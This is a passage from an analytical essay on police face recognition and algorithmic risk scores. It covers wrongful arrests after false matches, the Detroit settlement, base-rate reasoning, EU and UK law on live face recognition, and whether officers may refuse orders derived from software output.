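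Human review may fail even when an officer notices that a match is doubtful. In Oregon in 2025, the officer who used Mobile Fortify on M-J-M-A- wasn't sure it had identified the right woman, but the team kept her in custody.

### Wrongful arrests after a match

American detectives use face recognition more often to search stored photographs for a face from a security video after a crime than to look for people in a live crowd. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop in 2018. The software had linked a blurry image from the shop's video to an old driving licence photograph of him. The state police, who ran the search, had sent the result with a printed warning that it was an investigative lead, not grounds for arrest.

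After the software matched Williams, the Detroit police put his photograph in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft. She picked him, which formally confirmed the match, but she had only compared the same video with another picture of the same man. The software had selected Williams because he looked like the thief, so a person making the same comparison was likely to see the resemblance too. Green describes the arrest as resting solely on the match, which is right in substance because the line-up added no independent evidence. EU law requires a second reviewer for some biometric matches, but this review has the same weakness if the reviewer sees only the same two images.

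Police in other cases skipped checks that would have taken little time. Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos on his arms that the man in the video did not have. Nijeer Parks spent ten days in jail in New Jersey that year, although he had been about 30 miles from the crime and had a receipt to prove it. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although nobody had described the carjacker as pregnant. In her case too, a witness had picked her photograph from a line-up after a face recognition search.

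All four are Black. Green notes that the technology had low accuracy on Black faces at the time and that Detroit used it almost exclusively to investigate Black suspects. The publicly known cases cannot be used to calculate an error rate, because police departments rarely disclose how many searches they run or how often an innocent suspect is released without a lawsuit. In these cases, detectives had time and could have dropped the case, but they did not obtain evidence independent of the match, such as an alibi, a fingerprint or the location of a phone.

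### The Detroit settlement

Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024. Under the settlement, Detroit police may not arrest anybody based on a face recognition result alone, or based on a line-up that directly follows such a result. Before they put a person identified by face recognition in a line-up, they need independent and reliable evidence that links him to the crime. The department must train officers on the technology's risks and audit the cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant. A federal court can enforce the terms for four years.

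The settlement requires an officer to find evidence beyond the match itself. It therefore does not rely on his ability to tell a good match from a bad one, which London officers failed to do about half the time. Under this rule, a detective would have had to look for evidence that Williams had been near the shop, and would presumably have found none.

A determined officer could still count weak evidence as independent, such as the fact that a suspect lives a mile from the shop, which is also true of thousands of other people. The rule also binds only Detroit's police, so it does not cover immigration officers who scan faces in the city.

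It isn't yet clear how many wrongful arrests the settlement has prevented. A year or two without a new scandal would prove little, because such arrests rarely became public even before the settlement. The audit could show how often detectives used to rely on a match and a line-up. Comparing those files with warrant applications since 2024 would show whether detectives now bring better evidence or only describe the same kind of evidence differently. It would also help to know how often they abandoned a match because they found nothing to support it, since each case could be a wrongful arrest avoided or a guilty person missed.

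### Does a rule on human oversight make things worse?

Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, fourteen emphasised human discretion, and seven asked for "meaningful" human involvement. None of the seven defined what counts as meaningful. He found that policymakers rarely cited evidence that people can do the checking these rules require, and he thinks most of the evidence shows they can't do it reliably.

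Human review seems close to contradictory, because an agency buys an algorithm expecting it to predict better than its staff, then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Explanations can even make people trust wrong recommendations more.

Green also argues that if review doesn't work, requiring it makes a faulty tool look safe. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that COMPAS scores could be wrong or biased, but it allowed them in sentencing provided that judges use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that courts have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that the Wisconsin Supreme Court's worries remain if it is allowed to.

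The rule also shifts blame downwards. After Williams's arrest, the software's vendors and the police chief blamed the detectives. The chief spoke of "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, according to Green. He and the vendors had decided to use it in the American city with the largest share of Black residents.

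The best reply to Green begins with evidence he mentions himself. A technical fault in Allegheny County caused the child welfare tool to show staff some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They could also check the score against the caller's allegations and the family's records. Green's evidence on London also suggests that human review catches errors, if officers there dismissed about half of the false matches. Catching half the errors is a poor reason to buy a bad system, but once the system is in use, removing the reviewer would make things worse.

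Green agrees with that last point and doesn't want algorithms to run alone. The disagreement is about what agencies would do without oversight rules. If they would have to prove that a tool is safe or give it up, the rules do harm by giving them an easier option. If they would use the tool anyway, the rules at least give a wrongly selected person some chance that an officer will notice the mistake. *Loomis* supports Green to some extent, because the court approved a tool it distrusted by relying on judges' discretion. But the case doesn't show whether the court would have banned COMPAS if it couldn't have relied on that discretion.

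The later experiments weaken part of his case. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice, and neither the Dutch officers nor the civil servants simply deferred to the machine. But people can resist advice without correcting errors, and the Dutch experiments could not test whether they corrected any. They also used simple scores and route predictions. A language model's confident summary of a suspect's file may be harder to doubt, especially if its errors are plausible.

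Green would require an agency to justify a tool before using it, with experimental evidence that its staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body could then refuse the tool. He considers these safeguards insufficient for face recognition in policing and wants it banned, even if matches become more accurate, because he also objects to the surveillance. From that position, the Detroit settlement could look like another safeguard that legitimizes the technology. The settlement's defenders can answer that it gives the department, and not just the detective, duties that a court can enforce.

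The experiments he asks for would not be hard to design. Researchers could give serving officers old cases with known outcomes, plant wrong matches among them, and vary the time limit, the daily target and whether a supervisor has already approved the list. ICE has published no such test for ELITE.

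## When a machine's output can justify an arrest or force

After an officer has checked a face match and believes it is correct, he still has to decide whether he may stop or arrest the person, and then how much force he may use. Software can help him decide whether to arrest, since it may give him a reason to think this is the person the police want. The amount of force he may use depends on what the person does when the officer reaches him.

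If a camera outside a railway station correctly matches a passer-by to a warrant for shoplifting, an officer may arrest him. If the man runs, the officer may chase and restrain him but may not shoot him, however certain the match is.

### Force and the threat at the scene

The UN's Basic Principles allow an officer to fire at a person only when less extreme means are insufficient. The officer may fire to stop an imminent threat of death or serious injury, to prevent a particularly serious crim​e that gravely threatens life, or to arrest someone who poses such a danger and resists, or prevent that person's escape. Officers should normally identify themselves and give a clear warning first. Governments may not set these rules aside in a public emergency, and a superior's order does not always excuse an officer who breaks them. The principles are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard many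 of their key norms as binding, according to the Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life*.

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 states, including the United Kingdom. Article 2 permits potentially lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone from unlawful violence, to make a lawful arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. The arrest exception does not cover a shoplifter who threatens nobody. In *Nachova and Others v. Bulgaria* (2005), a military police officer had shot dead two unarmed conscripts who had escaped while serving sentences for absence without leave. The European Court of Human Rights held that officers may not use potentially lethal force against a fugitive who threatens nobody and is not suspected of a violent offence, even if he gets away as a result. It found the shooting unlawful although the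 police had identified the men correctly.

American courts judge whether force was reasonable from the point of view of an officer at the scene. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), they consider how serious the crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether he was resisting or trying to flee. An officer can learn only about the first of these factors from a list.

Software can still make an encounter more dangerous. If a record lists a man as a gun owner, officers will reasonably arrive in greater numbers and wear body armour, and they may be quicker to think he is reaching for a weapon. In *McCann*, the soldiers' mistaken belief about a bomb came from their superiors, and the Court criticised the authorities for making too little allowance for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A police force that sends officers out with a list of doubtful addresses has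 a similar duty. It should tell them how often the list is wrong and plan what they will do at a wrong address.

### How often a flag is right

Whether an output justifies a stop depends partly on how often such outputs are correct. That rate can be far lower than the system's advertised accuracy.

A hypothetical system scans everyone in a city of a million people, 1,000 of whom are true targets. It catches 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

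| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True targets | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

The police receive 10,890 names, of which only 900, about 8%, belong to actual targets. The seller could still honestly call the system 99% accurate, because it classifies 99% of the city's people correctly. Wrong flags outnumber right ones because the base rate, the targets' share of the population, is only one in a thousand.

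A flag still raises the chance that a person is a target from one in 1,000 to about one in 12. That gives the police good reason to look at his file, but not to break down his door.

Suppose the police then check another fact, unrelated to the data the software used, that is true of 90% of targets but only 5% of other people. About 810 targets and 500 other people would pass both tests, so 62% of the remaining names would be targets. A second look at the same photograph would help much less, which is why Detroit's settlement requires independent evidence.

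The size of the search also matters, because a larger database is likely to contain more innocent people who resemble the suspect. *Reckless Automation in Policing* (Joh 2022) reports that the search that led to Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit would have covered 49 million photographs. If only one innocent person in a million looked enough like the thief to produce a match, that database would contain about 49 such people.

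Some real systems produce far fewer false alerts than the invented one. The High Court judgment *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026) gives recent figures for live face recognition in London. From January to early September 2024, the cameras produced one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and only 2.1% of all alerts were false. Most passers-by were innocent, as in the invented city, but the cameras wrongly flagged about 0.003% of faces instead of 1%. At that rate, the invented system would flag about 30 innocent people and 900 targets, so 97% of its flags would be right.

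The London figures come from the police and don't show how many wanted people the cameras missed. In July 2024, partway through the period the figures cover, the force raised the similarity score needed to trigger an alert, which lowers the risk of false alerts. The force recorded 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025, four of which led to no contact with the person.

Longer watchlists also produce more errors. In laboratory tests commissioned by the force, the software wrongly flagged about one person in 60,000 when the list had 1,000 names, and one in 6,000 when it had 10,000. London's lists averaged 15,537 names between September 2024 and May 2025.

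An average error rate can also mislead an officer about the person in front of him. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, to his brother, whom a court wanted for breaching bail. Few people have a brother on the watchlist, but someone who does is much more likely than a stranger to set off a false alert, and he may do so again the next time he passes a camera.

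### Ten doors

Suppose the police have ten addresses, each with a score of 60%. If the scores are accurate, they should expect to find the person they want at six addresses and go to the wrong home four times. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten addresses are right is about 0.6%. A commander who orders all ten raids is almost certain to send officers to at least one wrong home, even though each raid looks equally well founded.

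The calculation assumes that somebody has tested the scores against outcomes. If the police find the right person at only 40% of the addresses scored at 60%, they should expect to be wrong at six of every ten, not four. The harm from a mistake also depends on what the officers do when they arrive. A polite knock takes a few minutes of an innocent household's time, while a forced entry at dawn could injure someone.

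An address score estimates whether a person is at an address. It is not evidence that he did anything, so the police need a separate reason to arrest him. Biometric Update argues that the score alone cannot show that he is inside a particular home at a given time, which a judge would require before issuing a search warrant. It says this helps explain why ICE's ELITE seems better suited to finding areas where officers can wait outside.

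### Suspicion about a particular person

American law requires individual suspicion, meaning specific facts about a particular person. An officer needs reasonable suspicion for a brief stop and probable cause, a higher standard, for an arrest. The Supreme Court has refused to turn either standard into a percentage, but its cases give some idea of the range. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine in a car with three men, none of whom would say whose it was, and arrested all three. The Court upheld the arrest of one of them. If only one man had been guilty, the chance that it was him would have been about one in three, though the Court thought it reasonable to infer that all three might be involved.

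By that standard, an 8% flag alone looks too weak for an arrest. Whether it could justify a brief stop is less clear. A 60% chance that a person had committed a crime would probably be enough for an arrest, but the 60% for each of the ten addresses measures something else.

Bystanders have stronger protection than the percentages alone suggest. In *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979), police with a warrant to search a bar and its bartender also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that being near a suspect did not by itself give police probable cause to search someone. Residents of an apartment complex who have no pin on ELITE's map are in much the same position.

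Immigration stops have made this less clear. In September 2025, in *Noem v. Vasquez Perdomo*, the Supreme Court let agents resume stops in Los Angeles that a lower court had restricted. Brett Kavanaugh, the only justice in the majority to give his reasons, wrote that agents need reasonable suspicion to stop anyone. He thought ethnicity alone was not enough, but that a combination of facts, such as a person's job, location, language and apparent ethnicity, could be, in a region where he estimated that about one resident in ten was in the country illegally. The dissenting justices objected that the same facts describe many people who are there lawfully.

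Kavanaugh's approach could help a government defend stops that begin with software, since an agency may argue that a pin can contribute to suspicion just as a place and a type of work can. The officer would still have to explain what the pin represented and why it made this person suspicious. For arrests without a warrant, the Oregon injunction also requires the officer to personally assess each person's risk of escape.

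Chicago's police scored people by their risk of becoming a victim or perpetrator of gun violence. By 2018 nearly 400,000 people had a score, including most Black men in the city aged 20 to 29, so merely having one did not set a young Black man apart from his peers. Joh reports that the city's inspector general found the scores and risk tiers unreliable. The scores drew on arrests that had not necessarily led to convictions, and a high score may have resulted in harsher charges for some people when police arrested them again.

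### Arrests on statistics alone

One argument for accepting statistical grounds is that police never have certainty. The law lets them base suspicion on witnesses, who may misremember faces, and informers, who may lie. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that an alert from a drug dog that has passed proper tests can normally justify a search, even though the dog cannot explain its alert. The defendant may challenge the tests. If software has passed a fair test and is right more often than a witness, allowing arrests based on the witness but not the software will lead to more wrongful arrests.

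Critics reply that a person can be probably guilty without any evidence specific to that person. Suppose 100 people leave a party, and police know that 90 of them helped to wreck the house. Each guest is 90% likely to be guilty. Yet arresting all 100 seems wrong in a way that arresting a man identified by a witness who is right 90% of the time does not. One explanation is that the witness would probably not have picked this man if he were innocent, while the 90% figure for the party applies to every guest, including the ten who did no damage.

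That explanation also makes the objection stronger against crime predictions than against a well-tested face match. A face match depends on the person's own face, so it resembles the witness's evidence, although it can be wrong when he only looks like the suspect. A crime prediction based on someone's neighbourhood, age and friends is closer to the figure for the party, because an innocent man who matched on all three would get the same score.

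Other objections apply to both. A witness usually accuses one person, while a system can produce 9,990 wrong names from a single scan. The errors can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If police have often searched one neighbourhood, its residents have more arrests on record, and software that counts arrests will send the police back there. Improving the calculations cannot fix this if the records are skewed.

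Defenders of drug dogs have a good point about testing, but a dog's alert justifies a search, not an arrest. If police find no drugs, they have some evidence that the dog was wrong before they arrest anyone. They can use independent evidence to check a face match in the same way.

### What European Union law allows

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that harm a person's legal position or significantly affect the person, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention. It also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination based on sensitive data such as ethnic origin, religion or health.

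In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid this rule by having a person approve every output. In a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, it held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score to decide whether to lend. The case concerned the EU's general data protection law, so a court would still have to extend the reasoning to the police. If one did, an officer's power to reject a score would not be a complete defence where officers nearly always accept the scores, as they do in Spain.

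Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. Police may therefore use software to help assess a suspect whose fingerprints were found at a burglary, but they may not use it to predict that someone will commit a burglary from his debts and postcode alone.

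Both limits leave room for argument. An agency might claim that its prediction does not rest "solely" on profiling because it includes one old conviction. Predictions about places, such as PredPol's boxes, generally fall outside the ban because they do not assess an individual. A European copy of the Los Angeles points system might not count as AI, since the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. Article 11 of the directive is not limited to AI, so it would cover the points system if software made the decision.

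#### Live face recognition and its exceptions

The AI Act bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to look for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder or armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

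Police in the EU may use live face recognition only if national law permits it and a court or an independent authority approves the use in advance. In an emergency, they may start at once and apply for approval within 24 hours. Even when the use is lawful, nobody may make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Police could not use live face recognition to look for the shoplifter at the railway station.

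The Act does not ban searching stored images for a face, but classes it as high-risk. For these searches and for permitted live use, two competent people must separately verify each match before anyone acts on it. However, if EU or national lawmakers consider this check disproportionate, they may exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities, which are the authorities most likely to use force after a match.

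The Act's two-person check is also not yet in force. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk police and migration systems to 2 December 2027. The delay gives governments and companies time to write technical standards and test their systems. Until then, people arrested after a stored-image search cannot rely on the check, though the bans and Article 11 already apply.

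The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If the police start using an intelligence service's system for ordinary law enforcement, the system comes under the Act, but the person they arrest may have no way to find out where they got his name. The European Convention still applies to the arrest, and Article 5 requires reasonable suspicion to arrest someone as a suspect.

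### Live face recognition in Britain

The United Kingdom has left the EU, so the AI Act does not bind its police. British courts have mostly judged live face recognition under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A police power that interferes with this right must be "in accordance with the law". This means that people must be able to find the rules and foresee how the rules might affect them, and that the rules must not give officers so much discretion that everything depends on their will.

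In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled that the force's use of live facial recognition was unlawful. Tomlinson (2020) calls the case the first successful legal challenge to the technology. The force had too few limits on whom it could put on a watchlist and where it could place the cameras. It had also failed to carry out a proper data protection assessment or meet its legal duty to consider equality.

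Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, made a similar argument against London's Metropolitan Police. They lost on 21 April 2026. By then the force had replaced the policy in use when officers stopped Thompson. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the new policy allows live face recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in security operations, or where specific intelligence suggests that a wanted person will be present. The policy also sets out who may go on each watchlist and requires senior approval.

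Software helps choose where police use live facial recognition, as well as which faces to flag. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, describes how the force divides London into a grid of hexagons and scores each one using three years of crime data. Hexagons that score in the top quarter for their local police area can count as crime hotspots. Officers may also rely on "operational experience". Thompson and Carlo thought this phrase too subjective, but the judges read it as the force's collective, evidence-based knowledge, not an individual's hunch.

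A clear rule can still cover most of a city. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research and the claimants' expert, estimated that the policy would permit cameras in 85% of the police district, once the access routes to hotspots were included. The force replied that the practical realities of London's streets made this impossible. The judges refused to admit his reports because they dealt with the policy's reach and effectiveness, not its lawfulness. That follows from the narrow question before them, but it does little to help someone who wants to cross London without being scanned.

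The judges did not decide whether scanning was necessary or proportionate, because the claimants had not asked them to. Page notes that the claimants barely developed the argument about race, and that the court declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, in south London. Thompson has said he will appeal.

#### What a London alert permits

Under the London policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further enquiries first or, if they honestly believe they must act immediately, as soon as possible afterwards. But the policy also sets a "general expectation" that officers will approach the person, subject to their assessment of the match and any risk. An officer who does not do so can therefore be expected to explain why.

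Thompson's experience shows how an approach by officers can become more coercive. According to Holgate and Farbey, the officers doubted that he was the man on the list, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give his fingerprints. Their doubt about the match should have weakened their case for detaining him, but they made him resolve it.

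To make an arrest in England, an officer must reasonably suspect an offence and have reasonable grounds to believe that the arrest is necessary, so a convincing match alone is not enough. LexisNexis' *ALK and another v The Chief Constable of Surrey Police* summarises a 2025 judgment in which the High Court confirmed that officers must genuinely consider less intrusive measures. A more accurate match does not make it more necessary to arrest a suspect who has a known address and would attend a voluntary interview.

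The UK government plans to replace the present patchwork of rules. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* proposed a statute with specific powers and duties, and an independent oversight body. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* reports that this body could pause deployments and that police would have to provide independent evidence that their software does not discriminate.

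The government also wants to use live face recognition for general immigration enforcement. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* questions whether this fits the government's promise to use the technology only where necessary and proportionate. The proposals are not yet law, so London officers still work under their force's own policy.

### What the affected person can learn and contest

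People on a watchlist usually learn about it when an officer stops them, because advance notice would help them avoid the police. London's police should normally announce deployments to the public on their website and put up signs near the cameras, though they may withhold advance notice in urgent cases or to protect intelligence. Signs let people take another street, but don't let them check whether the system might mistake them for someone else, such as a brother.

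Article 5 of the Convention entitles an arrested person to hear the reasons promptly in a language he understands, to have a court decide quickly whether his detention is lawful, and to receive compensation if it breached the article. The police can often explain an arrest by naming the offence and the basic facts. If they don't mention the software, the person may not know there is a match to challenge.

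The quickest way to contest a match is to show the officer that it is wrong. Thompson says in Big Brother Watch's *Responding to today’s judgment* that his bank cards and passport were not enough to convince the police. According to the judgment, the officers confirmed his identity using a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and let him go after checking the police database for information about his brother. The two accounts may describe different moments in the same stop. Either way, he depended on having documents with him and on the officers' willingness to believe them.

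EU law gives people some rights they can use afterwards. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, people may ask for the data that police hold on them and have errors corrected. If the police refuse or delay access to protect an investigation, the person can ask the data protection authority to check on their behalf. The AI Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. That right depends on the system's high-risk classification, so police suspects may be unable to use it before December 2027.

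In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a case about screening air passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime, the EU's Court of Justice barred self-learning systems that could change their own criteria without human review. One of its reasons was that people might be unable to understand why such a system had selected them, and so could not challenge the result effectively in court.

Joh describes criminal defendants in the United States whom software linked to a crime by analysing difficult DNA samples. They asked to see the source code and were refused. Vendors of such tools often claim that their methods are trade secrets. A defendant may not need all the code to show that a match is wrong, but without the error rates, the settings and the other candidates that the system returned, his lawyer cannot tell whether he was the best match of fifty or the only one.

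Lawsuits usually come after the damage is done. Detroit settled with Williams more than four years after his arrest. Thompson received a payment from the Metropolitan Police but lost his challenge to the new policy. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* describes the January 2026 arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer from Southampton. Police handcuffed him and held him for nearly ten hours after a search of stored images wrongly linked him to a burglary suspect in Milton Keynes.

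Thames Valley Police said its officers had made their own visual assessment before the arrest. The force also admitted to Choudhury in writing that bias in the technology may have caused the arrest. He is claiming damages from that force and from Hampshire's, whose officers arrested him.

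## Whether an officer may or must refuse

Suppose one of the Hampshire officers who arrested Alvi Choudhury after a false face match had looked at him and thought the photograph showed somebody else. The officer would have needed to know whether his force could punish him for refusing to make the arrest, and whether a court could punish him for making it.

An officer may refuse an order if nobody can lawfully punish him for refusing, and must refuse if obeying it would be an offence. Lawyers worked out these rules for orders that one person gives another, so it matters whether an entry on a screen counts as an order.

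### Whether software can give an order

An order is an instruction from somebody with authority over the person who receives it, so software, which has no rank or office, can't give one. Under American military law, a soldier can commit an offence by disobeying a superior officer, a regulation, or another member of the armed forces whom he has a duty to obey, but not by disobeying software.

A person can turn an output into an order, though. A supervisor does this when he approves a name and sends a team to make the arrest. A commander can also do it in advance with a standing order to detain anyone the system flags, which adopts every name on the list even though he may never see them. Russian law does much the same by attaching the exit ban to the summons, so a border guard who applies the ban is obeying that law and the superiors who enforce it.

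A court needs to identify who gave the order, whether the officer obeyed or refused. The prosecution has to show that somebody gave a lawful order if the officer refused it, and an officer who obeyed has to show who gave the order if he wants to use it as a defence.

When nobody has adopted the output, an officer who declines to act on it disobeys no order, even if he is under pressure to act. A Los Angeles programme document suggested that officers "may stop" a listed person, and the ICE team in Oregon had a daily arrest goal, but neither amounts to an order to stop a particular person. An officer who makes an unlawful stop under that kind of pressure will therefore find it hard to argue that he was only obeying orders.

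A soldier who made an honest mistake may have a separate defence. Under Article 32 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a mistake about the facts excuses a person if it means he lacked the intent or knowledge the crime requires. A soldier who sincerely takes a farmer for an enemy fighter may therefore escape conviction for a war crime even if no superior told him to shoot.

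### What the law says about obeying

After the Second World War, many defendants at Nuremberg argued that they had followed orders. In 1950 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, restated the tribunal's answer as Principle IV, under which an order does not free a person from responsibility under international law, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". An official in Xinjiang who feared detention had less of a choice than an ICE officer who feared poor weekly figures. The principle doesn't specify how serious a threat must be before a person no longer has a moral choice.

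Article 33 of the Rome Statute gives a subordinate slightly more room. The general rule is still that an order is no excuse, but the article makes an exception if three conditions are all met:

- he had a legal obligation to obey the government or superior who gave the order;
- he did not know that the order was unlawful;
- the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful, so the exception matters mainly for war crimes. Imprisonment can be a crime against humanity when it is part of a widespread or systematic attack on civilians. If a court found that a mass detention campaign was such an attack, an officer who knew about the campaign could not use his orders as a defence, even if he knew little or nothing about the person he detained. China has not joined the International Criminal Court, so this is unlikely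 to be tested on officers from Xinjiang.

American courts-martial apply a similar rule. Obedience is a defence unless the accused knew the order was unlawful, or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. The Manual for Courts-Martial also presumes that orders are lawful, with an exception for "a patently illegal order, such as one that directs the commission of a crime", as quoted by FIRE, an American free-speech group.

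| The order is | If the soldier obeys | If the soldier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful | He commits no offence by obeying | A court-martial can punish him |
| Unlawful, but not obviously so | He has a defence unless he knew | He commits no offence, but only if the court agrees that the order was unlawful |
| Manifestly unlawful | The order gives him no defence | He commits no offence |

A soldier with doubts is usually in the middle row, or fears that he might be in the top one. He has a defence if he wrongly obeys but none if he wrongly refuses. Obeying is therefore nearly always safer for him, and he can see this even if he doesn't trust the software.

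For police, Principle 26 of the United Nations principles of 1990 removes the defence of superior orders if officers knew that an order to use force was manifestly unlawful, the force killed or seriously injured someone, and they had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. The rule is narrow because it depends on what the officers actually knew and does not cover an order to arrest the wrong man if nobody is killed or seriously injured.

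Principle 25 requires governments to ensure that officers face no criminal or disciplinary sanction for refusing, in compliance with the principles, to carry out an order to use force, or for reporting other officers' use of it. An officer who refuses to break down the door of an obviously wrong address should be covered if his country follows the guidance. But he is protected only if he is right about the rules, and a superior can still give him worse shifts or pass him over for promotion without calling it discipline. Major General Sherman seems to have faced no formal sanction for objecting to the show of force in MacArthur Park, but an official questioned his loyalty.

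### Kafr Qasim and the black flag

The best-known test of a manifestly unlawful order comes from the trial of a paramilitary unit. Kafr Qasim was an Arab village in Israel, near the Jordanian border. Its residents were Israeli citizens, but they had lived under military rule since the war of 1948, with a nightly curfew from nine o'clock. In 1956, a few hours before Israel launched the Sinai War, the authorities changed the start of the curfew to five. Villagers who were away from home may not have known.

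The army assigned a Border Police unit attached to one of its brigades to enforce the curfew. Bilsky's *Kufr Qassem* describes how Major Melinki asked Colonel Shadmi what should happen to a civilian who came home without hearing about the change. Shadmi answered that he wanted no sentiment and no arrests, and added in Arabic, "God have mercy on them." Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan's men then stopped people on their way back to the village, took them out of their vehicles, lined them up and shot them. The unit killed 49 people.

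A military court tried the men in 1957 and 1958. Judge Benjamin Halevi wrote that a warning must "wave like a black flag" over a manifestly illegal order. Its illegality must be the kind that "pierces the eye and revolts the heart", provided the eye is not blind and the heart is not corrupt. A soldier at Kafr Qasim therefore could not defend himself by saying he felt nothing. Illegality that only a legal scholar could detect does not meet this test.

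*Black Flag at a Crossroads* (2013), a history of the trial, credits it with establishing the doctrine in Israeli military law. The article argues that the test came from the courtroom struggle between the two main lawyers as well as from the judges.

The defendants' testimony shows how a label can affect what a soldier sees. They repeatedly said they found it hard to tell Arab citizens from "infiltrators", Arabs who crossed the border without permission and whom the Border Police often shot at. Melinki asked the court who could guarantee that a woman with a large belly was pregnant and not a fighter with something hidden under her clothes. In his judgment, Halevi restored the villagers' names and replaced the soldiers' word "Arabs" with "citizens". A screen that labels a man a "suspicious person" could influence a soldier much as the word "infiltrator" did, and the soldier is less likely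 to hear anyone correct it.

Bilsky writes that the convicted men received pardons and that the security services promoted them. Shadmi was tried separately, but according to *Black Flag at a Crossroads*, even the prosecutor accused him only of minor procedural offences.

### The argument from hidden facts

The killers at Kafr Qasim could see nearly everything that mattered. They knew the rule, which was to shoot anyone outside after five, and they could see that they were applying it to unarmed people coming home. One man asked Dahan why he wanted to shoot them, and Dahan told him to shut up. A soldier who works from an automated list may see only a name and an instruction. This suggests an argument that he will hardly ever have a duty to refuse:

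1. A soldier must disobey an order only if it is manifestly unlawful.
2. An order is manifestly unlawful only if the soldier can see the facts that make it so.
3. An automated list hides the facts behind each selection.
4. So a soldier who acts on an automated list will seldom have a duty to disobey.

The case of Ms. T, the woman in Aksu who was detained after receiving four calls from a foreign number, shows why the argument is troubling. If an officer's screen had shown only "detain", he would have seen the same instruction for her as for a man who had planted a bomb. A government that wanted soldiers to obey could leave the reasons off the screen.

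The rule about soldiers only partly applies to the police, who often need grounds of their own. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that an instruction from a superior does not by itself give a constable reasonable grounds for suspicion. The constable must himself suspect the person, though he can base that suspicion on what he heard at a briefing. A constable who sees only a name and the word "detain" has no such basis, so he should ask for more information before making the arrest. The Oregon injunction similarly requires the arresting agent to personally assess the risk of escape.

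American police have more freedom to act on somebody else's suspicion. In *United States v. Hensley* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed officers to stop a man because of another department's wanted flyer without knowing the facts behind it, as long as the issuing department had reasonable suspicion. This works because somebody in that department knew the facts. If software produced the flyer and nobody examined why, a court would have to decide whether a calculation can count as the department's reasonable suspicion. That would be odd unless somebody had at least tested how often the calculation was right.

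The premise about visible facts is also too strong, because an officer can sometimes tell from the wording alone that an order is unlawful. The order at Kafr Qasim would have been manifestly unlawful even if the soldiers had fired into the dark, because no fact about a returning villager could have justified killing him for being late. Likewise, a standing order to shoot everyone on a list who runs away is plainly wrong whatever the list contains. The June 2017 order in Xinjiang told officials to send people to "concentrated training" if the officials could not rule out suspicion, so an official who read it knew that he might be detaining people against whom there was no evidence, even if he didn't know which ones.

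In other cases the officer finds the missing facts when he arrives. The four officers in the invented raid find a retired couple in bed, and the Russian border guard has the reservist's papers in front of him. An order that looked lawful at the station can become unlawful to keep carrying out. In war, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those carrying out an attack to cancel or suspend it if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. But this helps only people who are close enough to see something, and a gunner who receives coordinates for a building ten miles away won't see the family inside.

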